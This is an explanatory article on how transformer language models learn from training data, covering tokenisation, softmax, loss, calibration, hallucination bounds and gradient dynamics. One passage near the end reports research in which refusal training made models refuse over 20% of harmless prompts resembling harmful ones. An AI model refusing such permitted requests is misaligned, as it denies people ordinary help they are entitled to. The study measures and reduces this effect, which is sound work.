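# How transformer language models turn training data into outputs, and why the outputs reflect the data

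## What lies between a training corpus and a model's output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most of them use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 for machine translation. To train a model, developers collect a very large body of text, called the corpus, and have the network predict it piece by piece. After each round of predictions, a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. To produce text, another program runs the trained network repeatedly, each time choosing one piece and adding it to the text.

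The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) separates training, which sets the model's weights, from inference, which uses them to generate text. Little besides the weights passes from training to inference, so explaining why an output resembles the data means explaining what training puts into the weights and what inference gets out of them.

The steps from training data to output are easy to follow by hand when the corpus is very small. Suppose ten sentences in such a corpus begin with "the sky is", four from weather reports and six from children's stories.

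| Source | "blue" | "grey" | "green" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather reports | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Children's stories | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose that "blue" completes seven in ten of the sentences in a training corpus that begin "the sky is", but only half of those in weather reports. A model trained on this corpus is given the words "the sky is" and must predict the next word.

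### From text to a hidden vector

The network works on numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most developers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The pair ab occurs three times, so it is replaced by d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, which is replaced by e, leaving ede. These two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three and expand the vocabulary from three entries to five.

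On real text, common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several, so word frequencies affect the model before training sets any of its weights. English words tend to need fewer tokens because so much of the text is English. Jurafsky and Martin contrast this with the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whose twelve words become 27 tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for every model except the smallest, which has 64,256 and needs more tokens for the same text.

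Each token number picks out one row of a table of weights, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It had 512 entries in the original transformer and has 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them. Tokens that can replace each other in many sentences, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar rows. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) explains that what the model has learned about one therefore applies in part to the other. A model has to generalize like this because it can't rely on a table of contexts. With 50,000 tokens there are 50,000 to the tenth power, or about 10^47, possible contexts of ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any corpus.

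The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, describe the two working parts of each layer:

- Attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. A mask blocks everything that comes later, since predicting the next token is no task at all if the answer is in view.
- The feed-forward part treats each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero (or applies a similar function), and multiplies by a second matrix.

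Both parts add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector for "is" accumulates changes from layer to layer. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so without it the vector for "is" would contain no information about "sky".

The K2-Horizon models have between 28 and 64 layers. In the early layers, the vector at each position mostly represents the token it started from, and by the last layers it usually represents the next token. The top layer's output at the last position is the final hidden vector, h. Any information from the context that affects the prediction has to be in h, because the model predicts the next token from h alone.

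### From the hidden vector to a word

The output matrix W has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by h, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the token's score, called its logit. The vector of all the logits is z = Wh. A real h has thousands of entries, but suppose this one has two, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three tokens. If the rows of W are (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "grey" and (1, −2) for "green", the logits are 2, 1 and 0.

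The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for "blue", 0.245 for "grey" and 0.090 for "green". Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.718 times as probable. No token gets a probability of exactly zero, however absurd it would be. As Breeden points out, this step is multinomial logistic regression, with h as the predictors.

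The network outputs only these probabilities, and a separate program picks the token. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin call the results generic and often quite repetitive. The program can instead sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "green" comes up about once in eleven runs. With a full vocabulary, each odd token has a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that pure sampling picks one often enough to produce strange sentences. Operators therefore tend to restrict the draw to the most probable tokens or lower the temperature.

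Temperature is a number τ that divides the logits z before the softmax, so the probabilities become softmax(z/τ). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

| Temperature | "blue" | "grey" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

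All three rows use the same weights, so how often a user sees the model describe the sky as green depends partly on a setting unrelated to the corpus.

The network adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer context, repeating this until it produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An early "green" therefore affects the rest of the answer, because it is part of the context for every later prediction.

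### How training sets the weights

At the start of training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions. Language models are trained using the cross-entropy loss, which measures how bad a prediction is as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.408 for a sentence that ends in "blue", 1.408 for "grey" and 2.408 for "green", and the average over the ten sentences is 0.808. A model that gave each colour a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.099. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over K2-Horizon's 250,624 tokens would have a loss of about 12.4.

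Training requires no hand labeling, because the text itself contains the correct next word at every position. "The sky is blue" tests the model on "sky" after "the", on "is" after "the sky", and on "blue" after "the sky is". For each prediction, the model is given the actual preceding text, even where it would have guessed something else. The loss for a stretch of text is the average of the losses at its positions. Across the corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows a given context in the data.

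Small changes to the weights can lower the loss. For example, raising the first entry in the row for "blue" from 1 to 1.01 raises the logit of "blue" from 2 to 2.02. The loss then falls from 0.408 to 0.401 on a "blue" sentence and rises from 1.408 to 1.421 on a "grey" one, but the average over all ten sentences falls slightly, from 0.8076 to 0.8070. The gradient records how fast the average loss changes as each weight in the network changes, including the weights in the embeddings and the deepest layers. The backpropagation algorithm computes these rates together by working backwards from the loss. A gradient step then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and gradient descent repeats this step many times.

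Calculating the slopes over trillions of tokens for every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a sample of the corpus, called a batch. Breeden describes the resulting estimate as noisy but unbiased. A batch that contained only the four weather reports would raise the probability of "grey" more than the whole corpus would, and other batches would bring it back down.

The text a model trains on can be quite different from the text its developer has collected. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training models that reuse their layers, gives typical numbers. The pretraining run took 100,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, about 210 billion tokens in all, from a corpus of 2.28 trillion. It used about 9% of the corpus and repeated nothing, so the rest had no effect on the weights during pretraining.

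### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train models in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, is next-token prediction on the large corpus and uses most of the text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's model card lists publicly available internet data and licensed data as sources. In pretraining, a model learns only from the text left after developers remove duplicates, menus and other web page boilerplate, and whatever their filters class as low-quality or toxic. Jurafsky and Martin warn that toxicity filters often remove harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English.

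Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a plausible continuation, since lists of exercises look like this, but it is useless as an answer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through a combination of methods. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, with the same loss as before but computed only on the response tokens. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers use reinforcement learning. The model generates solutions, a program checks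 them, and training makes the correct ones more probable, so the text that shapes the weights here comes from the model itself.

The line between pre-training and post-training has blurred. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a fully open model, lists a "mid-training" stage and an extension to longer contexts before post-training. In *Closing the Loop*, mid-training consists of about 100 billion tokens formatted as instructions and responses. A "base model" from 2026 may therefore have already been trained on many examples of answering instructions.

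### What remains after training

When training ends, the model no longer has the corpus. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a machine that holds none of the training text. The tokeniser, which is downloaded with the weights, contains limited information about which strings were common. Any other influence of the training data on an answer must come through the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on at least twenty tokens of text for every weight, too many for the weights to store a full copy.

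Text in the model's context can also influence an answer. Many assistants can add search results to the context, users can paste in documents, and operators can supply a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's words. The model processes all of this text as tokens. None of it changes the weights, so its effect ends with the conversation unless someone supplies the same text again.

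If a user pasted the four weather reports into the prompt, the model could draw on them directly. The prompt "the sky is" doesn't include the reports, so if the model still assigns a higher probability to "blue" than to "grey", and to "grey" than to "green", its weights must contain some trace of the counts of seven, two and one.

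## What does next-token training reward?

The counts of seven, two and one determine the lowest loss a model can reach after "the sky is". A little algebra shows why the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to the counts, and how much any other prediction raises it.

### From tokens to whole documents

Since the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

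−log q(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ −log q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where q stands for the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "sky" 0.002 after that, "is" 0.2, and "blue" 0.665. The four losses are 2.996, 6.215, 1.609 and 0.408 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They sum to 11.228, which is also minus the logarithm of 0.0000133, the probability of the whole sentence.

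Lowering the token losses is therefore the same as making the documents in the corpus more probable. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so predicting one token at a time does not in principle limit what a model can learn about a text as a whole. If the last page of a detective story depends on the first, a model that captures the dependence gets a lower loss on the last page.

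### The lowest possible loss

Let p(v) be the share of cases in which token v follows a given context in the data. The average loss in that context is −Σ p(v) log q(v). Adding and subtracting Σ p(v) log p(v) splits it into two parts:

loss = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the exact frequencies, and training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, the extra loss from using q instead of p. The divergence is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ p(v) log [q(v)/p(v)], is at most Σ q(v) − Σ p(v), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if q and p agree on every token, so the best possible model reproduces the conditional frequencies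 of the data.

In the toy corpus, the entropy of the next word after "the sky is" is 0.802 nats, so no model given only those words can achieve a lower average loss.

| Probabilities of "blue", "grey", "green" | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.802 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.808 |
| one third each | 0.297 | 1.099 |
| 0.777, 0.222, 0.001 | 0.367 | 1.168 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.594 | 1.396 |

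The model in the bottom row gives "blue" the highest probability, as the best model does, so greedy decoding would produce the same answer from both. But the bottom-row model has a higher loss than a uniform guess, because cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, not just picking the most likely word.

The loss formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. If seven of the ten sentences had ended in "green", the best model would give "green" a probability of 0.7. The best prediction depends on what people wrote after those words in that kind of text, so a false sentence can be an excellent prediction in one document and a terrible one in another. In the toy corpus, when the context identifies the source, the best prediction becomes an even split between "blue" and "grey" for weather reports, and five sixths "blue" and one sixth "green" for children's stories. The lowest possible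 average loss then drops from 0.802 to 0.548. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by picking up clues about what kind of document it is predicting.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL(p‖q) weights each term by p(v), so the loss is infinite if a token that occurs in the data has a model probability of zero. Softmax rules out exact zeros, but the fourth row of the table shows that the penalty is already steep when "green" gets a probability of 0.001. By contrast, moving 1% of the probability to words that never follow "the sky is" adds only 0.010 nats to the loss. Under the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), ignoring "grey" and "green" altogether would give a penalty of only 0.357 nats, but any probability on a word absent from the data would make the penalty infinite. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes the log loss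 as a measure of coverage, because a model has to cover as much of the reference text as it can to score well. This is one reason models give some probability to a tail of odd tokens, which operators cut off when sampling.

### Calibration

Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so researchers can't measure how far a model's loss is from the minimum. But if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, about 70% of the answers it gives with probability 0.7 should be right, at least on subjects where that text is right. Researchers can test this agreement between probability and accuracy, which is called calibration.

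*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token training should produce calibration as a by-product, even for answers many tokens long. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a large set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence in its top answer would lower its loss. The argument assumes that training finds all the easy reductions in loss that such adjustments offer. This assumption is fairly weak, since it does not require the model to be anywhere near the best possible.

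A model can phrase the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so to make that answer less likely in every phrasing, it has to adjust the probabilities from the first token on. It can do this only if the hidden vector already contains information about which answer the model is likely to give. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for direct answers, but does not predict it for answers that emerge from a long calculation.

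To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, including the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct.

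Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference to calibration. Models with under a billion weights got many more questions wrong, but they were correspondingly less confident. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training contributes to this. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. Preference and reward methods optimise something other than how closely the model's probabilities match text frequencies, so the argument from unused reductions no longer applies.

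Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, also broke calibration on the mathematics problems by making base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much smaller than its accuracy.

These tests check answers against the truth, although training checks predictions against text. The difference matters little for ordinary trivia because most of what people write about capitals and film stars is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the result to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

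Calibration on short answers does not extend to long texts either. Cao and colleagues had base models from four families continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs, and compared the entropy of the models' predictions with their loss on human text. For a calibrated model, the two are equal. They started out close, but the entropy rose as the generated text got longer, because small errors entered the context and made later predictions less certain. On the Wikipedia passages and stories, entropy rose nearly as fast in large models as in small ones. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text, and in the largest models it made the entropy too low.

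### Errors learned from error-free text

When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a calibrated base model spreads its probability across the days of the year, so sampling produces a specific date that is almost certainly wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like this hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors arise even when the training text contains no mistakes.

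The proof turns the language model into a classifier. Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors, and build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Accept an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

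Here the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

Every error that the classifier accepts has a model probability above 1/E, so if the classifier accepts many errors, the model often generates errors. If the classifier instead rejects many valid statements, a large part of the training distribution lies below the threshold. When δ is small, about as much of the model's own probability lies there too. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most V/E of that probability, and errors account for the rest.

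Cross-entropy training keeps δ small because, if δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would lower the loss.

The bound is low where valid statements follow a pattern, as in spelling, because the misclassification rate is then low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the other birthdays in the corpus don't help a model rule out the 364 wrong dates for each person. Alan Turing had the idea during the war that the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next draw will be something new. If one in five birthday statements in a corpus concerns a person whose birthday it gives only once, then about one in five further statements from the same source would concern someone whose birthday is missing. A calibrated model gives these missing cases about the right total probability but can't pick the right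 dates. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, one should therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

This claim is about birthdays that are absent from the training data. The number of birthdays that occur once matters because it indicates how many others are absent. The model may well correctly reproduce those that occur once.

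The full theorem also subtracts 2/364 (for birthdays), δ, and a sampling-noise term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a 20% share of singletons, the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ for 100 million examples, and at least about 8% minus δ for one million.

Several assumptions stand behind the result:

- The training text is free of errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either fails, since base models also copy mistakes from their data.
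- Each correct answer is random and independent of all the others, so no answer helps to predict another.
- The training examples are independent draws, and the prompts at test time come from the same distribution.
- The model is calibrated, at least at the one threshold that defines δ.

The data must also be finite. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would produce no falsehoods. Neither would a model that answered "I don't know" to everything. They conclude that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated as predictors of text, so the loss of calibration after post-training may be desirable. Overconfident guessing and a learned habit of declining to answer both depart from the frequencies in the data, but only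 declining is an improvement.

### How far the theorem reaches

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models on 10,000 film records and varied the share of records that occurred only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the share of records that occurred once because the models also became less calibrated, which weakens the bound.

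They then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating some training examples. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, with little change in the accuracy of prompted recall. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

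Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not by itself solve the problem. They work in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, where true statements are rare among plausible ones and every statement absent from the corpus is equally likely to be true. Under those conditions, a model that gives any probability to unseen statements will almost certainly give some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The only complete solution in this framework is for the model to produce no unseen statements. The repetition experiments fit this result well, because extra copies of known facts move probability away from unseen statements.

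The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some untried formulas much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assume a "frontier" of candidates that have a reasonable chance of being true. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, on a snapshot of a materials database, varying the share of singletons, which are examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As that share rose, the models more often produced the exact formulas of materials added to the database after the snapshot. In a separate test of gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the original snapshot, correct new formulas and hallucinations rose together.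 With three or five training passes instead of one, calibration worsened as the share of singletons grew, and the gain in discoveries disappeared.

So the theorem seems correct about missing data, in that a model fitted to an incomplete sample gives probability to things outside it. The share of that probability that goes to falsehoods depends on how informative the known facts are about the unknown ones. The 20% figure applies to the extreme case where the known facts give no information about the unknown ones.

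Limited memory can also cause such errors, even when no data is missing. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers a model that has been given every fact, may decline to answer, and only has to tell facts from non-facts, but has limited memory. It proves that the strategy with the lowest loss gives all the facts and some non-facts the same high confidence. If a model must accept every fact, wrongly accepting only 1% of non-facts takes at least 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3 bits. Weights used for this are not available for grammar or reasoning, which lower the loss on far more text. A complete and accurate corpus would therefore not be enough to prevent confident errors about arbitrary facts.

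### Contexts that occur only once

For a short context like "the sky is", a model can match the frequencies in the data by counting which tokens come next. Most contexts are much longer, and a passage of a thousand tokens usually occurs only once in a corpus, so the data records only one next token for it. A model would get the lowest training loss by giving the token that followed each such passage a probability of one. Models do store some passages this way, but a model that did nothing else would have very high loss on new text that continued differently.

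An n-gram model predicts from a table of counts of short runs of tokens. More data does not fill in this table, because the amount of text needed grows exponentially with the length of the runs. Even for single words, more text reduces the share of rare ones only slowly. Cao and colleagues consider data in which the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, and show that the share of a sample taken up by items that occur once shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the sample size. They measured an α of 1.114 in a collection of stories. At that value, ten times as much text reduces this share by only about a fifth.

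The frequencies worth matching are therefore those of the wider source the corpus came from, and nobody can look these up for long contexts. The pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* repeated no text, so every batch was new to the model. The model could predict a batch well only if training on similar but not identical contexts had already moved its weights in a useful direction.

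## How does one training example change the weights?

Training on one sentence can change predictions in other contexts because the model uses the same weights for all of them. How much a prediction changes depends on how wrong the model was about the training sentence and how similarly the network processes that sentence and the other context.

### The prediction error

Let c be the token that came next. Writing out the softmax, the loss on that token is

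−log p(c) = −z(c) + log Σ exp(z(u)).

A small increase in the logit of any token v raises the second term at a rate of exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), which is just p(v). If v is the token that came next, the first term falls at a rate of 1. So the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

p − y,

where y is a vector with a one at the token that came next and zeros elsewhere. This difference is the prediction error. With the earlier probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a sentence that ends in "blue" gives an error of (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). If the model had given "blue" a probability of 0.99, the first entry would be only −0.01, and the sentence would hardly change the weights.

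The logits are z = Wh, so the weight in row v and column j of the output matrix affects only the logit of v, at a rate equal to entry j of h. Its gradient is the error for v times that entry. For the whole matrix, a gradient step is

ΔW = −η (p − y)hᵀ,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and hᵀ is h written as a row. The step adds a multiple of h to the row for the token that came next and subtracts smaller multiples of h from all the other rows. In the earlier example, h was (2, 1), so the gradient for the first weight in the "blue" row is −0.335 × 2 = −0.67. This is why raising that weight by 0.01 lowered the loss on a "blue" sentence by about 0.007.

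Backpropagation carries the same error to the earlier layers. It first computes Wᵀ(p − y), the gradient of the loss with respect to h. In the example this is (−0.245, 0.065), so the loss would fall if h moved a little in the direction (0.245, −0.065). This direction points towards the row for "blue" and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. Training cannot set h directly because h is not a weight, so backpropagation works out how each weight in the top layer affects h, then how the vectors entering that layer affect it, and so on down to the embeddings. Attention passes the error back to earlier positions, so training on "blue" after "the sky is" also adjusts the embedding of "sky".

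Baptista and colleagues show that the gradient for a token's embedding is a sum over the positions where the token occurs in the context, so a sentence without the word "sky" does not change the embedding of "sky". In the output matrix, however, each prediction changes the row for every token in the vocabulary, because no token's probability is exactly zero. Most of these changes are tiny.

### One sight of "blue"

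Suppose the output matrix starts at zero, so "blue", "grey" and "green" each have a probability of one third. Suppose also that h has length 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and training changes only the output matrix. One sentence ending in "blue" gives an error of (−0.667, 0.333, 0.333). The step changes the three logits by 0.333, −0.167 and −0.167, which raises the probability of "blue" to 1/(1 + 2e^(−0.5)), or about 0.452.

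In another context, with hidden vector h′, the logits change by the same amounts multiplied by the inner product of h and h′ (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). For vectors of length 1, the inner product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Inner product with h | Probability of "blue" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same context) | 0.333 | 0.452 |
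| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.427 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.280 |

The model now predicts "blue" more strongly in a similar context, even though "blue" never followed that context in training. This helps if the similar context tends to end in "blue". If it ends in "grey", the same step makes the prediction worse. With an inner product of 0.8, the loss on "grey" rises from 1.099 to 1.250. Only training on that context, or on others like it, can correct the mistake.

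Training a second time on "blue" in the original context raises its probability from 0.452 to 0.554. The gain is smaller than the first because the error has shrunk.

Now take all ten sentences in the toy corpus. They share the context "the sky is", so they share h, and the average of their y vectors is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Call this vector of data frequencies f. The average update is

−η (p − f)hᵀ,

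which is zero exactly when p = f. The updates therefore balance at the same point where the loss is lowest. Individual sentences still move the weights there. Each of the seven "blue" sentences raises the logit of "blue" by 0.3η, each of the other three lowers it by 0.7η, and the two totals are both 2.1η. A model that trains on one sentence at a time will thus keep fluctuating around the frequencies. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which makes the fluctuations smaller.

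### How an example affects other contexts

In real training, a step changes every layer, so the similarity of two final hidden vectors is only part of what links two contexts. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a formula that covers the whole network. If the model trains on context x, its log-probabilities in another context x′ change by approximately

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) (p − y).

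The last factor is the prediction error in the training context. The middle factor, K, is the neural tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry for tokens v and u is the inner product of the gradient of v's logit in x′ and the gradient of u's logit in x, both taken with respect to all the weights. The entry is large if the two logits depend on the same weights in the same way. A(x′) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change.

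If training changes only the output matrix, K has the inner product of h and h′ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as in the worked example. The formula is accurate for small steps. For the context with an inner product of 0.8, it gives "blue" a new probability of 0.435, slightly more than the exact 0.427.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates the kernel with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but it had almost no effect on a 0, because a 4 is more similar to a 9 than to a 0, for the network as well as for people.

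The kernel can change during training, because the gradients depend on the current weights. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) notes that the kernel stays almost constant in very wide networks with very small learning rates. In Ren's digit network, the kernel's size changed a good deal, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most was fairly stable after about the first 30 passes through the data.

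In another of Ren's experiments, a small network learned to sort points into three classes, and some points had labels that did not match the points around them. For such a point, the network's prediction first moved towards the class of its neighbours and only later towards its own label. Early on, the neighbours' combined updates were stronger than the point's own. Once the network predicted the neighbours well, their errors were close to zero, so the point's own error had more influence on its prediction.

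Ren and Sutherland also tested the idea on language models. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts and their preferred responses from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response during training.

| Response to the prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
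| The response in the training data | Rose throughout |
| A rephrasing of that response | Rose, then fell |
| A preferred response from the test set | Rose, then fell |
| The training response to a different prompt | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
| Ungrammatical text | Fell throughout |

Two effects explain most of the table. Training on a response raises the probability of similar text, but because probabilities must add up to one, it also pushes down the probability of all other responses, including similar ones. Rephrasings gained at first because they were similar to the training response. As the model learned that response, the error shrank and so did the upward push on rephrasings, until the downward push was stronger. Ungrammatical text was too different from the training response to gain at all.

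The response to a different prompt kept gaining probability even though it is a poor answer to this one. The model was also training on that response with its own prompt, and the kernel carried part of the effect over. By comparison, preferred responses from the test set are the same kind of text, but the model never trained on them, and their gains did not last. Ren and Sutherland offer this carryover as a hypothetical explanation of one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts that belong to another. The experiment supports the mechanism, but a rising log-probability does not show that a model would produce the wrong answer, since the log-probability can start very low.

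The same kind of spillover can affect refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". In the kernel, these prompts were very similar to harmful ones and stayed so throughout fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues then added a stage before the refusal training that pushed the hidden vectors of the two kinds of prompt apart, and the models refused fewer harmless prompts. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone, because changing how the network represented the prompts changed how far the training spread.

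### Is a trained network a kernel machine?

If each training step changes a prediction by an amount that depends on how similar the query is to a training example, the final prediction should be a sum of such changes. Domingos (2020) made this argument precise in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that stores training examples. It answers a query by comparing it with each stored example and adding up their contributions, with more similar examples counting for more. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), which discusses Domingos's theorem, points out that kernel machines are easy to interpret because the closest examples are responsible for the answer.

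The derivation takes the learning rate towards zero, so that training becomes a smooth path through the space of possible weights. At each moment t, the logits in context x change at a rate of −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − yᵢ), with the sum running over all training examples i. Adding up the changes along the path gives

final z(x) = initial z(x) − Σ ∫ K(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − yᵢ) dt.

Domingos states the result for a single output and rewrites the integral as a coefficient times a "path kernel", the tangent kernel added up over training. On this view, the weights are "a superposition of the training examples", and deep learning does not really discover new representations of the data.

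The formula is correct under its conditions, but it supports a weaker claim. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has a fixed coefficient, while here the coefficients depend on the query, as Domingos acknowledges. The paper also gives a version with constant coefficients, which moves the prediction error into the kernel. This weights the similarity of x to xᵢ by the error at xᵢ, so swapping x and xᵢ gives a different number, whereas a true kernel is symmetric.

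The claim about representations is even weaker, because the path kernel depends on the weights at every moment of training, and those weights depend on the data. Training can therefore change which contexts the network treats as similar, which is a large part of what people mean by learning a representation. The formula also can't replace training, because computing the path kernel requires training the network first.

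A kernel fixed in advance works for some networks. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes earlier work showing that training a sufficiently wide network is equivalent to kernel regression with the kernel computed at the network's random starting weights. Other researchers found that a kernel computed from a pretrained language model can imitate some forms of fine-tuning. This makes sense if fine-tuning changes the network's gradients only a little. A fixed kernel describes pretraining much less well, because pretraining has to build most of the similarities between contexts from scratch.

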